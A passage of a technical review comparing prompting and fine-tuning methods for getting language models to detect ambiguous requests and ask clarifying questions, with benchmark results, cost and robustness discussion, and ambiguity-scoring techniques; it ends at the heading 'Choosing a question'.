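# Prompting or training language models to handle ambiguous requests: cost and robustness

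## Ambiguous requests and the two ways of handling them

Most users of large language models type what they want in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. The model can guess at one reading, cover several, or ask a clarifying question to find out which one the user intended.

Most models respond to an ambiguous request by guessing what the user meant. Developers who want something better can leave the model unchanged and give it better instructions or more computation when it is used, or they can train it further to handle ambiguity differently. The usual view of this choice combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others: that instructions are cheap, that they are fragile, that training is expensive, and that its effects are robust.

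### A question with two answers

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compares how two models handled an ambiguous question about a company's tax table: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (The term refers to past losses that a company may set against later taxable profits.) The table has figures for both 2018 and 2019, but the user means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260. A model working from a prompt alone asked whether the user could provide more context, learned only that the question concerned the operating loss carryforward, and answered 131,028, which wrongly combined entries in the table. A model trained to clarify asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

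*PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of conversations about financial reports. To create some of its ambiguous questions, an annotator took a question that specified several things, such as a date and a type of loan, and removed one of them. A second annotator then wrote a clarifying question to recover the missing detail. About 13% of the dataset's 19,008 turns need clarification.

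Some researchers would call the carryforward question underspecified rather than ambiguous. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic ambiguity" for a request with several valid readings, each with its own complete answer, and "underspecification" for a request that lacks information anyone would need to do the task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the words and underspecification as dependent on context, so the same words can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. The carryforward question fits all of these descriptions, because it has two complete answers, lacks a year, and would be clear if the user had just been asking about 2019. The model faces the same choice in each case, so it makes sense to count underspecification as a form of ambiguity.

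*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which a request is ambiguous if it has more than one correct answer. A valid clarification is a restatement with exactly one correct answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original request. Two restatements that lead to the same answer count as the same clarification. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward at the end of 2019?" is valid. A question about some other tax item in 2019 might be just as precise, but it is not valid because its answer doesn't answer what the user asked.

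Tang and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity in the world from ambiguity that a particular model can act on. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that has information about only one of the films has no alternative to ask about. The two kinds of ambiguity should differ little for the carryforward question, since both figures are in the table given to the model.

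Whether a model should ask for clarification also depends on how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia. Boston, Massachusetts is so much more likely that asking which one was meant would only annoy the user.

### Rewriting, answering everything, and asking

The survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible responses to an ambiguous request into rewriting the request, answering every reading, and asking the user for clarification.

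A system that rewrites replaces the request with a fuller one before answering it. For example, it might add "as of December 31, 2019" because the conversation had been about 2019. This is often the right choice, as with follow-ups in the PACIFIC conversations such as "How about that for EMEA?", where the previous turn supplies everything that is missing and there is no need to ask a question. But Tanjim and colleagues rate rewriting as the only high-risk response of the three. The user normally doesn't see the rewritten request, so a wrong assumption passes straight into the answer. A plain guess has the same weakness because it also fills in the missing details, just without writing them down.

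Answering every reading of the carryforward question means giving both figures, each with its year. This may well be the best response in that case, since it adds only one number and the user can pick. But the approach scales badly. A table with ten years and four subsidiaries would produce forty answers, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, set the option aside because the number of valid answers can be vast. It also suits requests for information better than requests for action, because an assistant that can't tell which of two files to delete shouldn't delete both.

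Asking carries little risk of a wrong assumption, but it takes the user's time. Pu and colleagues, who study agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, note that questions interrupt the user, delay the work until a reply comes, and reduce trust when there are too many. The user study *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that participants noticed the error in 40% of flawed responses when they had first answered clarifying questions, and in 50% when they had not been asked any. Perhaps people check a response less carefully when they have just explained what they want.

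### Three skills

Zhang and Choi break clarification into deciding when to ask, choosing what to ask, and using the reply. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. The prompted model in the tax example was right to ask, but its question, "Could you provide more context?", gave the user no hint that the year was the problem.

*ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, found three main kinds of failure, one of which is the same generic question. In the other two, the assistant never asks. It either silently picks the most likely meaning (taking "clean up" to mean dropping the rows with missing values) or assumes a condition the user never stated, such as that the data are already sorted.

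Zhang and Choi tested separately whether models can use a user's reply to a clarifying question. They gave each model a good question and the user's answer, so the results didn't depend on the models' own questions. In one task, the model had to prefer the intended translation of an ambiguous English sentence over the alternative, where guessing would be right half the time. With the clarification, GPT-3 rose from 50% to 85.8%, but the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fell to 40.9%. These are old models, and current ones presumably do much better, but the result shows that a study that counts only questions can miss a model's failure to use the answers.

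### Over-asking, under-asking and selectivity

A model over-asks when it asks for clarification of a clear request, and under-asks when it answers an ambiguous request without asking for clarification. Selectivity is the rate of asking on ambiguous requests minus the rate of asking on clear ones. The invented figures below show why both rates matter.

| Invented model | Asks on 20 ambiguous requests | Asks on 80 clear requests | Selectivity |
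|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 0 points |
| Never asks | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 10 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 0 points |
| Tells them apart | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) | 70 points |

A model that always asks a question would get a perfect score on a test containing only ambiguous requests. It would be useless for judging ambiguity, because it asks regardless of the request, and 80 out of 100 users would get a question they didn't need. Li and colleagues produced nearly this behavior with a fixed template that makes a 7-billion-parameter model ask first and answer afterwards. The model asked a question on every request, ambiguous or clear. Its answers scored 0.177 on a zero-to-one measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.312 when the same model answered directly. When a different prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked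 on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones, so its selectivity was negative.

Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, and few applications would. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, put a price on each question instead. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and every question costs 0.1, so that

mean reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × (average number of questions).

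We can apply this to the invented models if we assume that each ambiguous request has two equally likely readings, that one question settles which is meant, and that the models otherwise answer correctly. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the model that always asks scores 0.90 per request, the one that never asks scores 0.80, and the one that tells requests apart scores about 0.94. With a penalty of 0.5, they score 0.50, 0.80 and 0.84. The model that tells requests apart scores highest in both cases, but whether always asking beats never asking depends on how much a question annoys the user.

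Current models mostly ask too few clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two human annotators judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague queries warranted a question, while Qwen3.5-27B, without special instructions, asked on about 2%. The annotators had some advantage, since they saw the complete query beside the vague one and so knew what was missing. Still, an inability to recognise ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet answer it anyway in ordinary use. Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Agents with a tool for consulting the user vary more. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too often and Gemini models too rarely.

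### Inference-only and training-based methods

An inference-only method leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) unchanged. It works through the prompt, extra samples, or other computation at the time of use. A training-based method changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones. Kim and colleagues use nearly the same labels for the methods they use as comparisons. Their "inference-only" group includes a plain prompt, a prompt with instructions about ambiguity, a check on whether repeated samples agree, and a procedure in which the model answers and then judges whether the question was ambiguous. Their "trained" group, the same models fine-tuned on various selections of labelled questions, did better overall.

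Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on pairs of requests and desired responses, adjusting the weights to make those responses more probable. To teach clarification, a developer pairs ambiguous requests with questions and clear requests with answers. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that SFT treats a needless question and a wrong answer as the same kind of mismatch, so what the model learns does not depend on how burdensome a question is.

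Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. The product of each pair serves as a correction to the large matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it can cut the trained parameters of GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three, with no added delay when the model is in use. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

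In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses or whole dialogues, without needing example answers to copy. A scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. RL can therefore reward a clarifying question for leading to a better answer.

In practice, a user simulator answers the model's clarifying questions. The simulator is a program, usually another language model, that has access to the intended meaning. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's true intent and had it play the user throughout training. Pu and colleagues built a simulator for testing that holds the details missing from the task, answers only questions about those details, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. Simulated users have a definite intent and state it when asked, which can't be expected of many real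 users.

Some methods are hard to classify as inference-only or training-based. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier to detect ambiguity from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while reading a question. The classifier needed 400 labelled examples each of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, but the language model's own weights never changed, so the method is inference-only. It may still inherit the quirks of its labelled data, as a fine-tuned model can. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's system is training-based. It freezes the model that writes the questions and answers, but it uses RL to train a small chooser that picks between them, and the chooser includes LoRA weights added to the model.

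### Two claims, not one

The claim that inference-only methods are cheap but less robust joins a statement about cost to a statement about robustness.

Cost includes at least set-up, computation for each request, upkeep and users' time. Set-up covers labelled data, training runs and the hours people spend writing prompts. Upkeep is the work of retraining the model or rewriting the prompt when the underlying model changes. Users spend time on the questions they are asked. Arguments that prompting is cheaper usually rest on set-up. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), for example, describes putting examples in the prompt as less resource-intensive because it updates no parameters. But prompting can use more computation per request, as when a method draws ten samples before every answer. In a test with human users, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents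 Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that a trained assistant used 1,420 fewer tokens per round than its untrained base, after adjustment for the number of questions, mainly because it did less internal reasoning. With enough requests, a saving like that could offset the cost of training.

Robustness is how well a method holds up when conditions change, such as when the subject area is new, the request is reworded, the dialogue is longer, or users are vaguer or less patient than the simulator. Researchers measure it with out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data. The coding study just mentioned found that prompting elicited far fewer questions than fine-tuning did, which is evidence that prompting is weaker on familiar data but little evidence that it is fragile. A low-scoring method can perform just as well in a new setting where a high-scoring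 one fails. Zhang, Duan and colleagues criticize both methods, calling prompts brittle and dependent on the model and warning that fine-tuning introduces dataset-specific biases. A fair test of robustness therefore has to measure how much performance each method loses when conditions change, as well as which one scores higher.

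## Prompting a model to notice ambiguity and ask

The simplest inference-only method is to instruct the model in the prompt to ask when a request is unclear. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tried this on a version of GPT-3 in *CLAM*. They took 200 trivia questions and wrote an ambiguous version of each, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The instruction raised the share of correct answers across the original and ambiguous questions only from 34.25% to 37.5%, because the model still rarely asked.

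Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did. But the weak early results led researchers to design more elaborate prompts, which either give the model examples or have it reason about ambiguity before it responds.

### From one instruction to several steps

A plain instruction needs one model call, which outputs either a question or an answer. Few-shot prompting also needs one call, but it puts sample requests and responses before the user's request. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used two examples. One was a clear question about a film's cast, followed by its answer, and the other was a request for Mother's Day gift ideas, followed by a question about the mother's interests.

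CLAM separates noticing ambiguity from responding to it. In the first call, the model is given a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question, and the output is the probability that it would label the user's question ambiguous. If that probability is low, the model answers the question in a second call. Otherwise, the model uses the second call to complete a sentence that introduces a clarifying question, and answers in a third call once the user replies.

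Kuhn and colleagues penalised over-asking by giving a correct answer 0.8 points instead of 1 if the model had asked for clarification of a clear question. CLAM scored 54.4%, against 48.25% for a prompt that made the model ask every time. Without the penalty they scored almost the same, 54.75% and 53.5%, so CLAM's advantage came from avoiding needless questions. The scores imply that, among the clear questions answered correctly with each method, the model had asked needlessly on 7 with CLAM and 105 with the other prompt. The test was fairly easy, though, because many of the ambiguous questions contained a telltale pronoun or vague noun, as did the examples in CLAM's prompt.

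ProCoT, short for proactive chain-of-thought, puts the reasoning and the decision into a single call. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, give the model a list of permitted actions, such as asking or answering. The model then writes an analysis of the ambiguity (t), an action (a) and a response (r), in that order. If D is the background document, C the conversation so far and A the list of actions, the probability of the whole output is

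p(t, a, r | D, C, A) = p(t | D, C, A) × p(a | t, D, C, A) × p(r | t, a, D, C, A).

The middle term should improve results because the choice of action now depends on a written analysis. Deng, Liao and colleagues compared this prompt with one that lists the actions but leaves out the analysis.

AT-CoT (ambiguity type chain-of-thought) makes the analysis more specific by having the model explain which types of ambiguity apply to a query before it writes a matching question. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) defines three types for search queries. A query can have several meanings, be too broad, or be too narrow for what the user wants. For "mirror effect in small room", the model might narrow the query by asking where the mirrors will be placed, or broaden it by asking whether the user wants general tips on decorating small rooms.

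| Method | What the prompt adds | Calls before the user gets a response | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | A sentence on when to ask | 1 | A question or an answer |
| Few-shot examples | Sample requests and responses | 1 | A question or an answer |
| CLAM | Labelled examples, then a separate prompt to ask or answer | 2 | An ambiguity score, then a question or an answer |
| ProCoT | A list of actions and a request for analysis | 1 | An analysis, a decision and a response |
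| AT-CoT | Three types of ambiguity and a request for analysis | 1 | An analysis, then always a question |

### What examples and reasoning added

In 2023 and 2024 these additions helped only a little. Deng, Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the PACIFIC conversations about financial reports. They measured F1, which combines the share of ambiguous questions the model catches with the share of its clarifying questions that are needed. ChatGPT scored 19.4 out of 100 when it chose an action without reasoning and 28.0 with ProCoT, while a model fine-tuned on PACIFIC scored 86.9. Even 28.0 is not much better than the score of about 23 a model would get by asking a clarifying question every time. It would catch every ambiguous question, but only about 13% of its clarifying questions would be needed.

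CLAMBER was a broader test, with about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Zhang, Qin and colleagues evaluated five models on 3,600 of these queries. The prompt offered a choice between answering and asking, and random guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT's accuracy at identifying ambiguity was 54.3% with a plain prompt and 57.4% when it reasoned first. Adding two examples to the prompt reduced its accuracy to 51.7%, and examples helped only once there were about twelve. The smaller models tended to call nearly every query ambiguous.

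Zhang, Qin and colleagues also warned that reasoning and examples could make small models overconfident. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the error rose from 28 points to 45 with reasoning and 44 with examples. But ChatGPT's fell from 30 points to 16 and 13, and no other model's rose by more than about 4. The evidence for the warning therefore comes mostly from one model, which is now very old.

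AT-CoT improved the quality of questions slightly but consistently. Tang, Soulier and Guigue ran Llama 3 8B on three datasets and measured how close its questions were in meaning to ones people had written. On ClariQ, a set of web searches, a plain prompt scored 79.3, free reasoning 80.0 and AT-CoT 82.0. A prompt that defined the ambiguity types but didn't ask for reasoning scored 78.8, so the definitions alone didn't help. The researchers had the model write several questions for each query and counted only the best match, which inflates the scores for all the prompts.

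They also tested whether better questions led to better search results. On web queries from 2009 to 2012, ranking quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.123 without clarification. After one exchange with a simulated user, it rose to 0.232 with the plain prompt and 0.244 with AT-CoT. About 90% of AT-CoT's improvement came from asking any reasonable question. AT-CoT asks about every query, so the study doesn't test whether the model can tell when to ask.

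### Several turns with difficult users

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested what models do after the user replies. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests of 12 types and continued each with six simulated users, producing 6,120 short dialogues. One user replies precisely and another refuses to say more, and the model should answer both. The other four are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves or say something false, so the model should normally ask again.

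On the opening request, where asking is always the correct choice, the ten models asked between 53% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time. These rates are far above the 5% or so that *Knowing but Not Showing* found in ordinary use, presumably because this test makes the model choose between asking and answering. The type of ambiguity mattered a lot. GPT-4.1 asked every time the goal was vague ("Help me write a report"), but only 64% of the time when the scope was vague ("Tell me about quantum computing"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked on only 27% of the scope requests. This may not be a failing, since many people who ask about quantum computing would be happy with an overview.

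Luo, Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls steeply as the dialogue goes on. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it falls from 87% on the first turn to 51% on the second and 21% on the third. But they appear to count a turn as correct only if the model also got the earlier turns right. For all ten models, the reported second-turn figure is within a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by average accuracy across the six users. For Llama 3.1 8B, 53.4% × 71.2% = 38.0%, which matches the reported figure. Second-turn accuracy on its own ranges from 58% to 77%. It is lower than first-turn accuracy for eight of the ten models, but often only modestly. GPT-4.1 falls from 78% to 72%, rather than to the reported 57%.

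The models differed most in how they handled different types of user. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly at least 94% of the time with users who were vague, off topic or contradictory, but only 14.5% of the time with the user who refused to say more, because it kept asking questions. Qwen 2.5 7B chose correctly 97% of the time with the precise user and 37% with the vague one.

Luo, Huang and colleagues propose ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into steps over five calls to an unchanged model. It extracts what the user has said, predicts which of the six kinds of user it is dealing with, tracks which details are missing or contradictory, decides whether to ask, and writes the response. On second turns, it raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.9% to 88.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best single-call prompts reached 73.0% and 66.4% respectively.

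The table shows how often the model asks again when it should and when it shouldn't. These rates are calculated from the accuracy for each user, then averaged over users and rounded.

| Model and prompt | Asks when it should | Asks when it should answer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | 84% | 54% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free reasoning | 87% | 80% | 7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AT-CoT | 84% | 48% | 35 points |
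| Llama 3.1 8B, ClarifyAgent | 98% | 30% | 68 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, basic prompt | 45% | 15% | 29 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, free reasoning | 62% | 24% | 38 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AT-CoT | 62% | 31% | 31 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ClarifyAgent | 90% | 15% | 74 points |

ClarifyAgent has an unusual advantage in this test because it sorts users into the same six kinds that were used to generate the dialogues, and the kind of user largely determines the correct action. It wouldn't have this advantage with real users, who don't come in six kinds. Still, removing the sorting step for Qwen lowered accuracy only from 88.0% to 81.5%, so most of the improvement must come from something else.

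### Why prompts change the rate of asking more easily than selectivity

With free reasoning, Llama asked slightly more often about ambiguous requests and far more often about clear ones. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence, offers a simple explanation. Suppose a model in effect scores each request for how ambiguous it seems, and asks when the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for clear requests and around 1 for ambiguous ones.

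With a threshold of 2, the model asks on 16% of ambiguous requests and 2% of clear ones, for a selectivity of 14 points. An instruction to ask more often lowers the threshold. At 0.5, the rates are 69% and 31%, and selectivity reaches 38 points, the highest this model can achieve at any threshold. At −1, the rates are 98% and 84%, and selectivity falls back to 14 points. A plain instruction can therefore help a model that almost never asks, but raising selectivity above 38 points requires the model to get better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. If the average scores were 2 apart instead of 1, the best threshold would give 68 points.

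*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found this pattern in the related decision of whether to refuse an unsafe request. More explicit instructions made 12 of 13 models more likely to refuse, without reliably improving their ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports similar evidence for clarification. When researchers asked models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most caught 60–80% of the ambiguous questions but also wrongly flagged many clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. A model prompted to act on such judgements will therefore ask about clear questions or fail to ask about ambiguous ones.

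Among coding agents, the ability to notice missing information depends heavily on the model. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave six models software problems with details removed. None consulted the user unless explicitly prompted to. When encouraged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling incomplete problems from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Changing the prompt's wording brought limited gains that varied by model. Asking was clearly worthwhile, though. When the prompt required it, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the incomplete problems reached 89% of its rate on the complete ones.

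Prompts can also make a model more selective about when to ask, as CLAM and ClarifyAgent show. Besides telling the model to ask, both make it assess the request in a separate step, using examples or a list of missing details, which may give it better evidence for deciding whether to ask.

### Better prompts as a baseline

Prompting also has practical advantages that these scores don't measure. A developer can write a prompt without labelled data, use it with a closed model, and change it within minutes if users complain about too many questions. Two products can also use the same model but prompt it to ask more or less often. Sometimes the model already has the skill and only needs to be told to use it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested models on tasks with hidden problems in text and images, found that OpenAI's o3 rarely chose to ask for clarification, although the questions models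 did ask were highly accurate.

Comparisons with trained models may underrate prompting if they use a single hand-written prompt. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a fine-tuning study, gave all seven of its prompted baselines the same system message. One message is unlikely to suit every model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents doing office tasks could decide for themselves whether to ask, and GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An instruction that gets Gemini to ask might make GPT-5.2 ask far too often.

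A stronger baseline would be a prompt revised to correct the model's own mistakes. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) developed one for GPT-5.4 in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. They collected 600 conversations between the model and a simulated user, half with no guidance on ambiguity and half with an instruction to clarify everything. An automated coding assistant reviewed each conversation for wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and revised the prompt to prevent recurring mistakes. The researchers repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the rules that appeared both times. The eight rules in the final prompt include asking about everything unresolved in one turn, treating the user's reply as final, and not assuming the most familiar reading.

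The table shows the percentage of conversations with none of the three kinds of mistake. Self-Ask is a hand-written prompt that has the model consider whether it needs to ask a follow-up question.

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Trivia | Database queries | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Clarify everything | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Self-Ask | 30.3% | 37.5% | 26.0% |
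| Optimised prompt | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

The optimised prompt did best on all three tasks, although its 2.4-point lead on charts is within the variation between runs. It improved the conversations but barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, since the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions before the end. On trivia, the instruction to clarify everything led to an average of 4.2 turns and nearly two repeated questions per conversation. With the optimised prompt, conversations averaged 2.1 turns and questions were rarely repeated.

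However, every request in this test was ambiguous, and the optimised prompt tells the model so. This meant Dutta and colleagues couldn't measure how often the prompt leads to over-asking. A developer could fix this by adding clear requests to the conversations and counting each needless question as a mistake. The method also needs example requests with known intended meanings, so it loses some of prompting's advantage of not needing labelled data.

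## Estimating ambiguity from samples and internal activations

Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous relies on the model's own judgement, which is often wrong. Other inference-only methods estimate ambiguity by running the model several times and measuring how much its output varies, or by reading its activations. They usually produce a score, and the model asks for clarification when the score passes a threshold.

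Researchers often evaluate these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random ambiguous request scores higher than a random clear one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the signal detection example above, the model whose selectivity could not exceed 38 points would have an AUROC of 0.76. On the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.60 limits selectivity to about 14 points.

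### Agreement among repeated answers

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, had Google's PaLM answer each question once by always choosing the likeliest next word, then ten more times with some randomness. They calculated two measures of confidence:

repetition = (samples that match the first answer) / 10

diversity = 1 − (number of distinct samples) / 10

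Suppose a model first answers the carryforward question with the 2019 figure, then gives the 2019 figure six more times and the 2018 figure four times. Repetition is 0.6 and diversity is 0.8.

Cole and colleagues tested these measures on AmbigQA, a set of Google searches for which annotators have written out the possible readings. Repetition predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the probability that the model assigned to its answer. With only three samples, repetition still reached 0.77. But an answer counted as correct if it fitted any of the readings, so a high score doesn't mean that the model answered the question the user had in mind. The measures were less useful for detecting ambiguity itself, where the best one classified 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

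The reason is that answers can vary for two different reasons. If d stands for a possible reading of question q, the probability of answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over the readings d.

A model's sampled answers may disagree because it interprets the question in different ways or because it understands the question but doesn't know the answer. Suppose one model reads the tax table perfectly but uses 2018 half the time and 2019 the other half. Another understands a question about an obscure composer's birth year but answers 1841 half the time and 1843 the other half. Their agreement scores are the same, but asking the user would help the first model and waste time for the second. Ambiguity can also be missed when the answers agree, because a model that always assumes 2019 gives ten identical answers to an ambiguous question.

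Part of the problem may be the labels, because Cole and colleagues suggest that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous. For example, someone asking where the World Cup will be usually wants the country, but a fan in the host country may want the cities.

The proportions among samples may also be inaccurate because models learn a distribution over next words less accurately when it is more spread out, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. In their analysis, storing a distribution over k equally likely words takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single certain word. They studied next-word prediction in general, not ambiguous requests, but the result suggests that sampled proportions are least reliable when there are many plausible continuations.

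### Simulating the user's reply

Intent-Sim, a method from Zhang and Choi, tries to isolate uncertainty about what the user means. The model writes one clarifying question and then plays the user, answering that question ten times. A second, smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing. If n_c of the ten replies fall into group c, the score is the entropy of the groups:

u = −Σ (n_c / 10) × log₂(n_c / 10).

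Entropy measures how spread out a set of possibilities is. It is 0 bits when all the replies agree and 1 bit when they split evenly into two groups. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", which a translator can't put into French without more context, the model asked what type of trunk it was. Six of the simulated replies described the back of a car and four described a storage chest, so the entropy was 0.97 bits. The model didn't have to translate the sentence, so its knowledge of French didn't directly affect the score.

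The method depends heavily on the clarifying question, which can introduce an unlikely reading. When asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. A fifth of the simulated users then answered nominations, though few real users would mean that.

Zhang and Choi measured how well Intent-Sim's score predicted whether clarification would improve the model's output. Across six combinations of model and task, its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Intent-Sim beat the three alternatives in four of the six, but its average AUROC was 0.55, barely above the 0.54 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy applies similar grouping to the model's answers instead of simulated replies. When the model could ask about only 10% of requests, choosing them by Intent-Sim captured an average of 14% of the improvement available from clarifying everything,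 while choosing them at random would capture about 10%.

### Rewording the question without interpreting it

Another approach is to reword the question and check whether the answers change. But when a language model does the rewording, it tends to pick one reading, which removes the ambiguity before it can be measured. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on AQuA, a set of questions about photographs. Paraphrasing the questions with a model gave an AUROC of 0.637, no better than the 0.644 from repeatedly sampling answers to the original questions, while mechanical word swaps gave 0.708.

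Chen and colleagues describe two ways to reword questions mechanically. One applies eleven fixed rules, such as replacing "largest" with "biggest", expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or adding "Hey so" at the start. The other uses the model's internals to find the three words that most affect its output, and replaces only those. The model answers the original question five times and each altered version once, so the fixed rules need at most 16 answers per question.

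A smaller model then estimates how far each pair of answers agrees, giving a matrix A with entries between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the ambiguity score is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_q).

In effect, U counts the distinct answers. It equals 1 if they all agree, 2 if they form two groups with nothing in common, and a value in between if they partially agree.

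The fixed rules had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 across three model families, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best alternative in the main comparison. Some of this lead may come from using more answers than the sampling alternatives, which used ten. The lead was larger for questions about images, where the fixed rules averaged 0.67, than for text, where they averaged 0.59.

The best result was 0.79, for Gemma 3 27B on AQuA. At the threshold that worked best on the same data, the detector flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of 180 clear ones. A model that asked whenever the detector flagged a question would have a selectivity of 44 points. The errors show both weaknesses of measuring variation. Of the 164 ambiguous questions the detector missed, 154 had an unclear reference to something in the picture, and the model could pick the most prominent object however the question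 was worded. Counting questions made up 22 of the 46 false alarms, and their answers may have varied because the model was bad at counting.

The rules can also change what a question means. "Who won?" might refer to a team, but "Which person won?" can't.

### Separate scores for the request and the action

Drawing ten or more samples at every step is slow for an agent that takes many steps. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent write down two numbers in a single pass at each step. Request uncertainty, u, is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if it leaves something open and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence, c, is the agent's estimate that its next action will help. The rule is

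ask if u ≥ 0.5; otherwise act.

An agent with only one confidence score can't distinguish a vague request from a clear but difficult one. With two scores, it can report low confidence in an action without asking the user an unnecessary question. But both scores are self-reported, so this method is a form of prompting and may share its biases.

Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. F1 for deciding when to ask, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks. Both averages were about 0.28 higher than with a prompt for a single confidence score. However, an agent that always asked would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), well above the shopping average and about the same as the household one. The models decided correctly whether to ask 49% of the time for shopping and 68%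 for household tasks. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were needed, but it asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests.

| Method | Score | Model outputs needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Repetition or variety among answers | 11 per request | 58% accuracy at detecting ambiguity, against 53% for always saying "ambiguous" |
| Intent-Sim | Entropy of simulated user replies | 11 per request | AUROC 0.50–0.63 for predicting whether clarification helps |
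| Fixed-rule rewording | Effective number of distinct answers | Up to 16 per request | AUROC 0.50–0.79 for detecting ambiguity |
| Request uncertainty | The agent's own rating from 0 to 1 | 1 per step | F1 of 0.46 and 0.68 for asking |

### Choosing a question

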